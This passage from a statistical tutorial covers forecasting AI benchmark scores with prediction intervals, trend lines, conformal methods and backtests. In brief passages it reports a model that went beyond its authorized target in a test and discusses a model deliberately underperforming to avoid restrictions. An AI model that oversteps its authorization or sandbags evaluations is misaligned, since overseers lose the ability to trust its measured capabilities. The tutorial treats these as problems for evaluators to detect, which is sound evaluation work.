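Pooling all kinds of models doesn't solve the problem either. Across the 38 models on ARC Prize's list from June to November, there is little apparent trend, with a rank correlation of only 0.28 between date and ARC-AGI-2 score. But scores range from 1.9% to 95.8%, and including small models obscures the trend within product lines. In six lines with more than one release (Gemini Flash, DeepSeek Flash, Claude Fable, Claude Opus, Grok and Inkling Small), scores rose in nine of the ten steps from one version to the next. The full list may be adequate for predicting the score of a model the evaluator knows nothing about, but it would be a poor basis for predicting that of the next Gemini Flash.

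Prediction intervals are better suited to traits that developers don't push steadily in one direction. Refusal rates are a plausible example, since refusing too much and refusing too little both cause problems. With Fable 5, Anthropic's new cybersecurity filter blocked more harmless requests, while a later update to the biology safeguards reduced such errors. Refusal rates could therefore vary without a trend, and the rank correlation would be a sensible way to check.

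Safety traits can also change abruptly once a developer starts working on them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI had built the test after an incident of that kind, so forecasters had reason to expect a lower rate from the next model, and the models' results were therefore not exchangeable.

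## Adjusting for release date and for scores already known

An evaluator who expects the next model to beat the earlier ones can fit a pattern to the old scores, such as a steady rise with release date, and use it to predict the new score. Then only the deviations from the pattern have to be exchangeable, which is usually more plausible for AI models than assuming the scores themselves are.

### A prediction interval around a trend line

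Suppose model $j$ came out at time $x_j$ and passed $y_j$ items. Ordinary regression fits the line that minimizes the squared departures, and the prediction interval at a new time $x_0$ is

$$\hat y_0 \pm t_{k-2}\, s\,\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{k}+\frac{(x_0-\bar x)^2}{\sum_j (x_j-\bar x)^2}}.$$

Here $\hat y_0$ is the height of the line at $x_0$, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the departures from the line, calculated with $k-2$ degrees of freedom because the line's height and slope are estimated from the same data. The first two terms under the root are the same as in the formula without a trend. The last term allows for error in the slope and grows with the square of the distance between $x_0$ and the average release date, so the interval widens for later release dates.

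For the ten invented models, we can use the order of release as the time, as if they had come out at equal intervals. The line rises by 5.47 passes per model and reaches 154 at the eleventh. The departures have a standard deviation of 7.64 passes, so the interval is

$$154 \pm 2.306 \times 7.64 \times \sqrt{1+0.1+0.367} \approx 154 \pm 21.3,$$

or about 133 to 175 passes. Without the trend, it was 81 to 167, centred on 124. A score of 170 would have looked suspiciously high before, and is now within the expected range. A score of 110, which the old interval would have let through, is now far too low.

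With real models, the evaluator should use actual dates. If the eleventh invented model came out after twice the usual gap, the forecast would be about 160, with an interval of 137 to 182.

The variance around the line is 58, slightly more than the 52 we found earlier by subtraction, because it also allows for having estimated the slope. Binomial luck accounts for about 46 of it. That leaves a standard deviation of only 3.5 passes for real differences between models of the same age, but ten scores are too few to estimate this precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the total standard deviation around the line runs from about 5 to 15 passes.

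If the true trend were curved, consecutive departures would form long runs on the same side of the line. The invented departures switch sides in eight of the nine steps. Five positive and five negative departures in random order would switch at least that often about 4% of the time, which is odd but not enough to justify a more complicated model. The formula also takes the straight line as given. If the evaluator tried several curves and kept the best fit, the interval is somewhat too narrow.

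### Why a straight line fails near 100%

A straight line has no upper limit. In the running example, the interval's upper end passes 200 at the fifteenth model and its centre does so at the twentieth. Fitting the line to the log-odds avoids this. The fitted log-odds rise by 0.12 per model, which gives these intervals:

| Model | Line through the counts | Line through the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 133–175, centre 154 | 133–168, centre 152 |
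| 14 | 146–195, centre 170 | 145–178, centre 164 |
| 20 | 170–237, centre 203 | 163–191, centre 181 |

For the eleventh model, the two intervals differ mainly at their upper ends. A score of 170 is inside one and just outside the other, so it is borderline. The choice of scale matters more for later models, as the benchmark nears saturation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that benchmarks usually saturate in one to three years.

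The scatter also changes near the limits. *A benchmark is a sensor* fits S-shaped curves to benchmark scores and finds that they describe the averages fairly well, but that scores vary less near the ends of the curve than in the middle. A single standard deviation on the percentage scale would therefore make intervals too wide near 100%. On the log-odds scale the problem is reversed, because a given amount of luck covers a larger distance there when scores are high. The binomial mixed model handles both if it includes a term for release date:

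$$\ln\frac{\pi_j}{1-\pi_j} = \nu + \beta x_j + \beta_j, \qquad \beta_j \sim N(0,\sigma^2).$$

In the running example, adding the date term lowers the standard deviation between models from about 0.36 to about 0.09, by a rough calculation.

The true limits of a pass rate may not be 0% and 100%. Before fitting its index of model capability, Epoch AI rescales scores so that random guessing counts as zero and the highest achievable score counts as one. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the first version of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, had errors in about 40% of its items, so its ceiling was far below 100%. With guessing rate $g$ and ceiling $c$, the log-odds become $\ln[(p-g)/(c-p)]$. If 20 of the 200 invented items had faulty answer keys, using this formula would lower the upper prediction limit for the eleventh model from 168 to 164.

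### Date, compute or a capability index

Release date is the easiest predictor to obtain, but it leaves much unexplained when a list includes both strong and weak models. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) extracts a main capability factor from many models' benchmark scores and finds that release date explains about half of the factor's variation. Removing the effect of date from every benchmark cut the factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, so some models still tend to score higher across benchmarks than others of the same age.

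Adding training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, to release date did not help on the 58 models with known compute. The correction was smaller with both (9.3 points) than with date alone (16.5). Compute is also missing for most commercial models, but where it is known, it may still support a one-sided limit. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the score that only the best models exceed at each level of compute. They fitted this boundary to earlier models and checked it on later ones. The share of later models below it was within 2 percentage points of the intended share on four of six tasks, but in mathematics the boundary kept moving up.

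A capability index combines many benchmarks into one number per model. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its index uses a statistical approach borrowed from educational testing to estimate each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so AI models that took different tests can be compared. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, reports that estimated capability rose linearly over time, even though the method uses no dates. This linear trend makes the index easier to extrapolate than a single benchmark's score, which has to level off. But a new model's index is unknown before testing, so an evaluator must forecast it from the release date or estimate it from the model's first scores.

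### Forecasting in one step or two

Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of predicting a benchmark score from release date or compute. In two of them, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the score against either release date or the logarithm of compute. In the other four, they first used a straight line to predict a capability measure from date or compute, and then used an S-shaped curve to convert that measure into a benchmark score. One capability measure was PC-1, the first principal component of the models' scores on several benchmarks, which is roughly a weighted average. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers.

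The data covered 38 models and six benchmarks. The backtest used an expanding window, with the models sorted by release date and divided into four groups of about equal size. It fitted each route to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and finally to the first three to predict the fourth. The error counts only models at the frontier, meaning that no earlier model (or, for compute, no model with less compute) had scored higher.

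| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from release date | Starting from compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Through Elo | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.082 | 0.105 |

These are root-mean-square errors, so the best route's forecasts were typically off by about 8 percentage points. If such errors were normal and centred on zero, a 95% interval would extend 16 points either side of the forecast, or 32 passes on a 200-item suite. The invented models follow their line more closely than that. Pimpale and colleagues measured the size of the errors but not the coverage of any interval. With so few frontier models, the gap between 0.082 and 0.095 may be due to chance.

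Release date is a weak predictor when the models include those behind the frontier. In a separate comparison of all models, a curve based on date had an error of 0.146, against 0.102 for compute, 0.080 for Elo and 0.068 for the measured PC-1. Small and large models come out at the same time, so date can't distinguish them. This matters less for a laboratory's next leading model.

They forecast each model's Elo rating from its release date, then its benchmark score from that rating, because nearly all leading models have an Elo rating. Their forecast of 87% on SWE-bench Verified for January 2026 was about 6 points too high, well within this method's usual error. Part of the miss may come from the curve's ceiling, which they set at 100% before OpenAI reported that some of the benchmark's tasks were flawed.

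For the same month, they forecast 66% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and 0.73 on RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering and gives human experts a score of 1. They also forecast when models would match those experts. The central estimate was December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The interval is wide because a small error in the estimated slope causes a large error in the predicted date.

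### Seed scores

A seed score is a result the evaluator already has for the new model, such as its score on a cheaper benchmark. If the earlier models were run on both benchmarks, the same regression formula applies, with the seed score in place of the release date.

In the running example, release order explains 84% of the variance in the scores, so a single seed suite would need a correlation of about 0.92 with the target suite to predict the scores as well. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 and the eleventh model scores 1.5 standard deviations above the earlier models' average on the seed suite. The forecast is then 148 passes, with an interval from 126 to 171, about as wide as the interval based on release date.

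Seed scores are more useful when the new model is a leap forward. If its seed score were three standard deviations above average, the interval based on that score would shift to about 145 to 200. The interval based on release date would stay at 133 to 175, because the date contains no information about the leap.

New models often come with dozens of published scores, but ten earlier models are too few for a regression on dozens of predictors, because each predictor uses up a degree of freedom. Most earlier models are also missing some of the scores. A method for this case has to find a simpler structure in an incomplete table of scores.

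### BenchPress

Zeng and Papailiopoulos built BenchPress for this purpose. Their table, fixed in May 2026, has 84 models as rows and 133 benchmarks as columns. Of its cells, 2,604 (23.3%) contain a score.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two numbers per model, or factors, describe most of the table. The first is general capability, and scores on all 133 benchmarks rise with it. The second separates long-document and coding tasks from web search by agents and competition mathematics. Two factors predicted hidden scores better than one or three, even when they removed the newest 17 models and predicted each from older ones. Two factors also explained over 90% of the variance in every fully observed part of the table they examined. This last result is less impressive than it sounds, because one of those parts had only four benchmarks and another had only six models.

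BenchPress fills in the missing scores in four steps:

1. It converts percentage scores to log-odds.
2. It rescales each benchmark to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
3. It fits the rescaled score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as
$$\hat x_{mb} = \bar x + (\bar x_m-\bar x) + (\bar x_b-\bar x) + u_m\cdot v_b,$$
where $\bar x$, $\bar x_m$ and $\bar x_b$ are the averages of the whole table, the model's row and the benchmark's column. The vectors $u_m$ and $v_b$ have two entries each and capture how well the model's profile suits the benchmark. A penalty keeps them small where data are scarce.
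4. It reverses the rescaling and the log-odds conversion.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid part of each model's scores and predicted them with a median error of 4.6 percentage points. Using each benchmark's average as the prediction gave an error of about 10 points. On an enlarged table from August 2026, their method's error was 4.4 points.

Hiding cells at random is an easy test, because the table still contains models released after the target model. A stricter test used 27 models from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1, each with more than 20 scores. For each target, the program used only models released earlier, plus 1, 5 or 10 randomly chosen scores of the target. The median error was 9.20 points with 1 known score, 4.83 with 5 and 2.57 with 10.

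Those figures make extra seed scores look more valuable than they are, because the calculation counts every revealed score as a prediction with zero error. Grok 3 Beta, for example, had 21 scores in the table. With 10 of them revealed, at least 10 of the 21 errors are zero, so the reported median of 0.5 points is no larger than the smallest error among the 11 hidden scores. If the errors are roughly normal, a model with 34 scores (the middle value among the 27) would have median errors on the hidden scores alone of about 9.5, 6 and 4.6 points with one, five and ten seeds. The reported errors for the three targets with the most scores, where ten zeros matter less, are consistent with these estimates, at 4.2, 4.2 and 5.7 points with ten seeds. Going from one seed to five therefore still reduces the error a lot, but going from five to ten reduces it only modestly.

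The error also depends on which benchmark scores are already known. Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched for the five benchmarks that best predict the rest of the table and found GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, which gave a median error of 3.93 points. A cheaper set had a median error of 4.55 points. Both figures again count the revealed scores as having zero error. The search also used the same table on which the errors were measured, so the errors would probably be larger for another set of models.

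### How wide and how reliable the BenchPress intervals are

BenchPress uses a conformal method to put an interval around each prediction, setting the width from its errors on scores it has hidden. A small neural network first estimates a risk $r$ for each missing cell, roughly the size of the likely error. Its inputs include how much several prediction methods disagree and how much data the table has for the model and the benchmark. The program then takes the hidden cells in the other parts of the data, divides each actual error by its estimated risk, and finds the value $q$ that 90% of these ratios stay below. The 90% interval is $\hat s \pm q\,r$, where $\hat s$ is the predicted score.

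The resulting intervals are about 20 points wide at 80% coverage, 27 at 90% and 35 at 95%. The 95% interval covers a third of the scale, even though the typical error is under 5 points, because a minority of predictions miss badly. On a 200-item suite, the 95% interval would span 71 passes, compared with 43 for the trend line through the invented scores and 86 for the interval without a trend.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos checked coverage by hiding ten scores from each of 23 well-documented benchmarks. Between 79.8% and 80.0% of the hidden scores fell inside the 80% intervals. The median interval was 32 points wide when 5 other models' scores on the benchmark were visible, and 23 points wide when 20 were.

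They did not run that check on later models. The hidden cells came from the same table as the cells that set the widths, so the method should produce close agreement. The time-ordered test of 27 models reports only median errors. With five seeds, the adjusted median error was 6 points, about 1.3 times the 4.6 points found when hiding cells at random. If the widths stayed the same, a nominal 90% interval would then contain only about 79% of a new model's scores. The risk estimate accounts for the number of seeds, which should widen the intervals somewhat, but whether it widens them enough is unknown. The prediction intervals by Cai and colleagues have been tested on larger members of known model families, which is a related check. The boundary by Zhang and colleagues has been tested on later releases, but only as an upper limit.

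Certain features of a benchmark or model made errors larger:

| Harder to predict | Easier to predict |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks on which models' scores differ widely | Benchmarks on which scores are close together |
| Benchmarks that few models have taken | Benchmarks with many scores |
| Benchmarks unlike any other in the table | Benchmarks that closely track another |
| Models without built-in reasoning, and weaker models | Reasoning models, and stronger models |
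| Models with few known scores | Models with many known scores |
| Models unlike any other in the table | Models with a close match |
| Models much newer than those in the table | Models with recent predecessors |

The row on newness comes from an experiment that predicted the newest third of models from either the oldest third or the middle third. Errors were clearly larger when the predictions used the oldest third, so an evaluator who uses such a table has to keep it up to date. Model size had no clear effect, although only 25 models had published sizes.

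### When no seed score exists

Before a model has any results, an evaluator could ask a language model for an estimate. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, had GPT-5 predict the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o from written descriptions of the tasks. The mean error was about 15 points, compared with 21 to 23 for always predicting the average score. An error of 15 points is too large for most decisions about a single model, but such predictions could help an evaluator decide which benchmarks to run first.

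Giving the forecasting system the new model's name improves the forecast, at least when its training data covers that model. Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, asked three language models to estimate named systems' accuracy on various benchmarks. Given two systems, the language models picked the better one 77% to 80% of the time, while choosing the newer one was right only 64% of the time. The advantage shrank for systems released after the language model's training data ended, which are the systems an evaluator most wants to predict. For those systems, published scores on other benchmarks did best, at 83%. Even a few known scores are therefore likely to predict a new model's results better than its name does.

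### Weighted conformal intervals for drifting scores

If scores drift in a way that no simple line describes, the evaluator can give recent models more weight. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, show how to do this with conformal intervals. Each earlier model $i$ gets a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, fixed before anyone looks at the scores. A natural choice is $w_i=\rho^{\,n+1-i}$ with $\rho$ below 1, so that weights shrink by a constant factor with each step into the past. With $R_i$ for the absolute error of a prediction rule fitted on separate data, the interval is

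$$\hat y \pm Q_{1-\alpha}\left(\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{w_i}{1+W}\,\delta_{R_i} + \frac{1}{1+W}\,\delta_\infty\right), \qquad W=\sum_{i=1}^n w_i.$$

Here $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the $1-\alpha$ quantile, and the point masses, including the one at an infinite error, work as in hierarchical conformal prediction. If the errors are exchangeable after all, the weights do no harm and coverage is still at least $1-\alpha$. If they are not, coverage can fall short by at most

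$$\frac{1}{1+W}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\, d_{TV}\big(R(Z),R(Z^i)\big).$$

Here $R(Z)$ is the list of errors in the true order, and $R(Z^i)$ is the same list after model $i$ and the new model trade places. The distance $d_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is zero if the swap leaves the distribution of the list unchanged, and close to one if the list would almost always reveal whether the swap had been made.

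The evaluator can guarantee 90% coverage under exchangeability, but drift reduces that guarantee by an amount that depends on unknown distributions. Barber and colleagues call the result meaningless if this amount is very large, as it is for the raw scores of the ten invented models. If scores rise by 5.5 passes per release with a standard deviation of 7.6 around the trend line, a simple version of the bound with equal weights allows a shortfall of 83 percentage points, so a nominal 90% interval would be guaranteed only 7% coverage. Actual coverage could be much higher.

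Halving the weight with each step back reduces the possible shortfall to 34 points, but it puts half of the total weight on the infinite error, so no interval with more than 50% coverage is finite. With geometric weights of ratio $\rho$, the highest coverage a finite interval can have approaches $\rho$ as earlier models are added, but never reaches it. Weights that shrink by 10% per release therefore can't produce a finite 95% interval. If they shrink by 1%, 22 earlier models are enough, but the interval hardly adapts to drift.

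Heavy weighting also shrinks the effective sample size, which makes coverage vary more from one data set to the next, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021). By the usual formula, ten models whose weights fall by 30% per release have an effective sample size of about five.

The method suits long series much better than benchmark histories, which are short. Barber and colleagues tested it on records of Australian electricity use, where the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to it. For benchmarks, the weights are most useful as a backup. The evaluator first removes the trend, then applies mild weights to the departures from the trend line. The possible shortfall in coverage is zero if the line is right, because the departures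 then all have the same distribution, and the weights limit the shortfall if the line is slightly wrong.

### A change after the last observation

No adjustment protects against a pattern that changes after the last score in the data. Suppose a new training method lifts the eleventh invented model 20 passes above the old line, to an expected score of 174. The interval from 133 to 175 would then miss the model's actual score a little over 40% of the time. Giving recent models more weight would not help, because they all came before the change.

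Statistical tests for an acceleration have the same limit, because they need scores from after it began. Epoch AI also notes that its work on detecting accelerations considers only a single break in the trend, while real accelerations might be more gradual.

Seed scores come closest to a solution because they come from the new model itself, so a general leap in ability raises them along with the target score. They fail when the relation between the seed and target benchmarks changes, for instance if a developer trains heavily for the seed benchmarks but not for the target. Zeng and Papailiopoulos likewise caution that the two-factor structure is specific to their current table, and that later models may need a third factor.

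An evaluator with a few seed scores can tell some of these cases apart. If the eleventh model passes 185 items and its seed scores are equally far above the old trend, faster progress is the likely explanation. If its seed scores lie on the old trend, the evaluator should check for leaked items or a change in the test setup before accepting the result.

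## Backtesting the interval and reporting it

For the eleventh invented model, the trend line gives an interval of 133 to 175 passes, and the formula without a trend gives 81 to 167. Both are supposed to have 95% coverage. A backtest checks a method's coverage by fitting the method on models released before a certain date and testing its intervals on later models.

### The procedure

1. Sort the models by release date.
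2. Choose how many models the first forecast needs. The running example starts with five.
3. Fix every other choice in writing, including the setup, the scale, the trend, the stated coverage and the rule for merging near-duplicate models.
4. Fit the method on the first five models and compute an interval for the sixth.
5. Record the interval's width, whether it contains the sixth score and, if not, on which side it missed.
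6. Add the sixth model to the data, refit, predict the seventh, and continue to the end of the list.

Forecasters call this rolling-origin evaluation. The data used to fit the forecast can grow with each step or keep a fixed length, according to *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025). Letting it grow is usually better for benchmarks because their histories are so short. *Greykite* (2022), a paper on LinkedIn's forecasting software, recommends moving one step at a time and matching the test period to the real forecast horizon. An evaluator who needs forecasts six months ahead would therefore hold out the six months of scores that follow the fitting data at every step.

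Step 3 is the easiest to break by accident. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) warns that later data can leak into a test during data preparation, for instance when someone rescales a whole series before splitting it. With benchmarks, this happens if the evaluator picks the score ceiling after looking at all ten models. Old scores can also change when a benchmark's makers correct faulty items. *Reading the Room with AI* (2026), a study of economic forecasts, handled a similar problem by using the official figures available at each forecast date, not later revisions.

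The evaluator also has to decide whether to keep earlier models that are related to the target. *Beyond Scores and Rankings* (2026) used the ten newest of 39 model configurations as targets and dropped two earlier configurations that belonged to the same group as a target. Dropping them is right for testing predictions of an unrelated model, but a test of forecasts for a lab's next model should keep that lab's earlier models.

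If a language model makes the forecasts, it may have seen the results in training. Park and colleagues therefore also had GPT-5 predict 79 results from newly released papers before search engines had indexed them. The mean error was 15.0 points, or 14.1 with web search.

### Five forecasts from ten scores

In the running example, the procedure produces five forecasts with each method:

| Model | Passes | 95% interval without a trend | 95% interval from the trend line |
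|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 121 | 75–146 | 89–167 |
| 7 | 142 | 81–144 | 100–158 |
| 8 | 131 | 77–156 | 114–168 |
| 9 | 137 | 81–156 | 117–167 |
| 10 | 155 | 83–158 | 123–167 |

Both methods' intervals contain all five scores, so the hit count doesn't distinguish them. Without a trend, all five scores lie above the centre of the interval, by 21 passes on average. With the trend line, two lie above the centre and three below, at an average distance of 9 passes. These distances are worth recording along with the hits.

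This backtest is biased in favor of the trend line because we chose the line after seeing that the ten scores rise, so only the eleventh model's score can test it properly.

### Random hiding and whole laboratories

A quicker check is to hide each score in turn and predict it from all the others. *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models* (Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari, 2019) calls the result "overly optimistic" when the task is to predict the future, because later observations help to predict earlier ones. With the invented scores, predicting each model's score from the average of the other nine gives errors that sum to exactly zero, so the method looks unbiased even though all five of its forward forecasts were too low.

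A random split of the data can understate the error on future data, by an amount that varies. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) tested three statistical models that predict clicks. With a random split, their calibration errors were 55%, 55% and 74% of the errors on the nearest future day. From a second starting date, the figures were 52%, 96% and 117%, so one model looked slightly worse under the random split. For benchmark scores, Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found larger errors when they used only AI models released before the target model.

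Leaving out a whole laboratory tests predictions for a model from a laboratory with no earlier results, which is a different task from predicting another model from a known laboratory. Liu and Rue (2022), in *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models*, use school grades to explain that predicting for a new student in a known class differs from predicting for a student in a new class, and that the test has to match the task. *A Practitioner's Guide to Bayesian Inference in Pharmacometrics using Pumas* (2023) makes the same distinction between new patients and later measurements of known patients.

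Suppose an evaluator leaves out lab E, which built models 5 and 10. The forecast of model 5 then shows how well the method handles an unfamiliar lab, but it uses models 6 to 9, which came later. To test forecasts for a new lab's next model, the evaluator also has to leave out every model released after the one being forecast. The evaluator would then predict model 5 from models 1 to 4, and model 10 from models 1 to 4 and 6 to 9.

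### How little a short backtest proves

Suppose a longer backtest gives 18 hits in 20, or 90%. The exact 95% confidence interval for the method's true coverage runs from about 68% to 99%. A method with 68% coverage would get 18 or more hits only about 2.5% of the time, and one with 99% coverage would get 18 or fewer about as rarely. For the five hits out of five in the running example, the interval runs from 48% to 100%.

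A backtest in which 18 of 20 intervals contain the actual result is therefore inconclusive. A correct 95% method would capture 18 or fewer about 26% of the time, and a method with only 80% coverage would capture 18 or more about 21% of the time. Even with a perfect record, it takes 36 forecasts for the lower confidence limit on coverage to rise above 90%.

Comparisons between methods have the same problem. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026) compared methods for forecasting the carbon intensity of electricity, using forecasts from 14 starting dates. The newer methods had lower errors in all six comparisons, by 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points, but the preregistered rule required a difference of about 3 points, so the study counted all six as undetermined.

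These calculations also assume that the forecasts are independent, which is false when one strong model exceeds its upper limits on several suites. Suppose five models are each tested on four suites, and 18 of the 20 intervals contain the observed pass rate, with both misses from the same model. Four of the five models then had no miss, and the confidence interval for that share runs from 28% to 99.5%. The target for this share is below 95%, because a model counts only if all four of its intervals hold. The evaluator should report the hits both by interval and by model.

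Real forecasts show this clustering. *AI forecasting one year in* describes a contest in which forecasters expected the best scores in June 2022 to be 12.7% on the mathematics benchmark MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The results were 50.3% and about 68%, both in the far tails of the forecasts. The MATH result came out on June 30, the cut-off date, so a cut-off one day earlier would have excluded it. *AI forecasting two years in* reports its author's own forecasts for the following year, when both results fell well inside the expected range. Because the two forecasts missed together in one year and succeeded together in the next, the four results are closer to two independent observations than to four.

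Having many forecasters doesn't make up for testing against only one year of AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who predicted results on five benchmarks for the end of 2025. Their median forecast was 20 points too low on Cybench, 7 too high on SWE-bench Verified and almost exactly right on FrontierMath.

### Scoring width and misses together

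An interval from 0 to 200 passes never misses, so coverage alone can't show which method is better. The interval score adds a penalty for misses to the width. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ with stated coverage $1-\alpha$ and an observed score $y$, Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, give it as

$$IS_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\ l-y) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\ y-u).$$

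A lower score is better. For a 95% interval, each pass by which the result falls outside the limits adds 40 points. Raising the upper limit by one pass adds 1 point for the extra width but removes 40 whenever the result is above the limit, so the two effects balance when the result is above it 2.5% of the time. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by stating the limits they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule with this property proper.

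Now suppose the eleventh model passes 170 items:

| Method | Interval | Width | Penalty | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a trend | 81–167 | 86 | 40 × 3 = 120 | 206 |
| Trend line | 133–175 | 42 | 0 | 42 |

The trend line's interval scores much better, but if the model had passed only 110 items, that interval would have scored 42 + 40 × 23 = 962, against 86 for the wider interval without a trend. A score from a single result is also very sensitive to small changes in the number of passes. With 167 passes instead of 170, the interval without a trend would have scored 86 instead of 206.

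Bracher and colleagues reduce this sensitivity by combining intervals at several levels with the absolute error of the median forecast $m$:

$$WIS = \frac{1}{K+\tfrac12}\left(\tfrac12|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,IS_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

With 50%, 80% and 95% intervals, the result at 170 passes is about 26 for the method without a trend and 8 for the trend line. The gap is still large but no longer depends mainly on three passes.

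The evaluator averages the interval scores over the whole backtest. Neither method missed on models 6 to 10, so each method's average score equals its average width, which is 72 passes without a trend and 57 with one. If the suites differ in length, the scores should be converted to percentage points before averaging. If each model took several suites, averaging within each model before comparing methods is safer, much as *Reading the Room with AI* averaged related losses before testing for a difference. Some conformal methods give infinite intervals when there are few groups. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) leaves these intervals out of the average and reports their share separately.

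### Several forecasts at once

Suppose a new model is tested on twenty suites, each with its own 95% interval. If misses were independent, the chance that at least one result falls outside its interval would be $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. But one model's forecast errors on different suites are correlated. With the invented standard deviations used earlier for labs, models and suites, the correlation between errors on two known suites is about 0.68, and the chance of at least one miss is roughly 31%.

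The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of intervals. For twenty suites, each interval needs 99.75% coverage, which gives at least a 95% chance that all twenty hold, however the errors are correlated. This widens each interval. With ten earlier models, the multiplier rises from 2.26 to about 4.1, so the interval without a trend would run from 46 passes to beyond the maximum of 200. The trend interval would run from about 114 to 194.

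If the evaluator knows how the errors are correlated, simultaneous intervals can be narrower than Bonferroni's. The evaluator can use the crossed model to simulate all twenty scores together, and widen the intervals until all twenty contain their scores in 95% of the simulations. At a correlation of 0.68 and with known standard deviations, the multiplier would be about 2.8, compared with 3.0 for Bonferroni. The difference is small, so Bonferroni is a reasonable default.

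The same problem arises when one interval has to contain the pass counts of all of the next three models on a suite. The *predint* package, documented in Menssen (2025), extends the bootstrap calibration to this case by drawing several future counts for each artificial history and requiring all of them to fall inside the interval. In the running example, if there is no trend, Bonferroni gives about 68 to 180 passes for three models, and the simultaneous interval would be only slightly narrower.

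### Limits fixed before the test

For many decisions only the upper limit matters. The trend line's one-sided 95% upper limit for the eleventh model is 171 passes. Suppose a safety policy requires extra protections at 170. The upper limit is above that threshold, and the forecast chance of reaching it is about 6%, so the developer would be wise to have the protections ready before the test.

An upper limit can also give early warning that a suite is becoming too easy. Suppose the evaluator wants to replace the suite once a model could pass 180 items. For the fourteenth model, the two-sided upper limit is 195 on the straight line and 178 on the log-odds line. The replacement should therefore be ready by the fourteenth model if the evaluator uses the straight line, but it can wait a little longer if the evaluator uses the log-odds line. Building a suite can take months, so it is safer to plan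 for the earlier date.

The evaluator should choose the method and the limit before the test. A score of 170 is inside the straight-line interval but outside the log-odds one, so an evaluator who chose afterward could call it either normal or surprising.

### A score outside the interval

Some scores fall outside their prediction intervals by chance. Suppose 2% of test runs contain a serious fault, and that such a fault pushes the score outside its 95% interval half the time. In 1,000 runs, faults would put 10 scores outside and ordinary variation about 49. Only about one in six of these scores would come from a fault, so a score outside its interval is a reason to investigate the run but doesn't establish that the run was faulty.

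The setup is the easiest thing to check. The evaluator can check a sample of the answers for cut-off responses, refusals, tool failures and grading errors, then rerun one or two earlier models to see whether their scores have also changed.

If a score is unusually high, the next explanation to check is that the model had already seen the items. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, has a published set of items and a similar private set. Across 13 models, scores on the two sets differed by at most 0.16 points, so a model that did far better on the published set would stand out. Without a private set, the evaluator can sort the items by date and look for a sudden drop in the pass rate on later ones. *InteractBench* (2026) did this for six models on programming problems from progressively later years and found no such drop. Finding no drop is weaker evidence against leakage,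 because a model that had seen items from every year would show no drop either.

An unusually low score could mean that the model is deliberately underperforming, perhaps because a high score would bring restrictions. The interval can reveal this only if the effect is large. A model that could pass 154 items would have to deliberately fail more than 21 of them to fall below the trend line's lower limit, and a score of 135 would still be within the interval. A low score on a dangerous skill is more suspicious if the model does as well as expected on harmless tasks that need the same skill. The evaluator can then check whether other prompts or a short period of further training raise the score sharply.

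If none of these checks explains a high score, the model may be much better than its predecessors. Equally high scores across seeds would support this, especially on items written after the model's training ended. The data used to calculate the next interval should then include the new score, even though it will make the interval wider. Dropping the score as an outlier would cause the same alarm at the next release.

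### A model report

A reader can judge a prediction interval only if the evaluator states what went into it. The entry that people most often leave out is the exchangeable unit, meaning the thing that the method treats as interchangeable between past and future. Here is a report for the running example, written before the eleventh model's test:

| Entry | Running example |
|---|---|
| Target | Model 11's passes on the same 200 items, with one attempt per item and the same prompt and harness |
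| Data | One score each for models 1 to 10, all from the evaluator's own runs, with no missing models |
| Cut-off date | The day of model 10's test; no later scores or corrections |
| Exchangeable unit | A model's departure from the trend line, not its score |
| Method | Straight line through the counts by order of release; $t$ multiplier with 8 degrees of freedom |
| 95% interval | 133 to 175 passes (66% to 88%) |
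| One-sided 95% upper limit | 171 passes |
| Alternative | 81 to 167 passes without a trend |
| Backtest | Models 6 to 10: five hits in five forecasts; 95% confidence interval for coverage 48% to 100%; average interval score 57 passes |
| Known weakness | The evaluator chose the trend line after seeing all ten scores |
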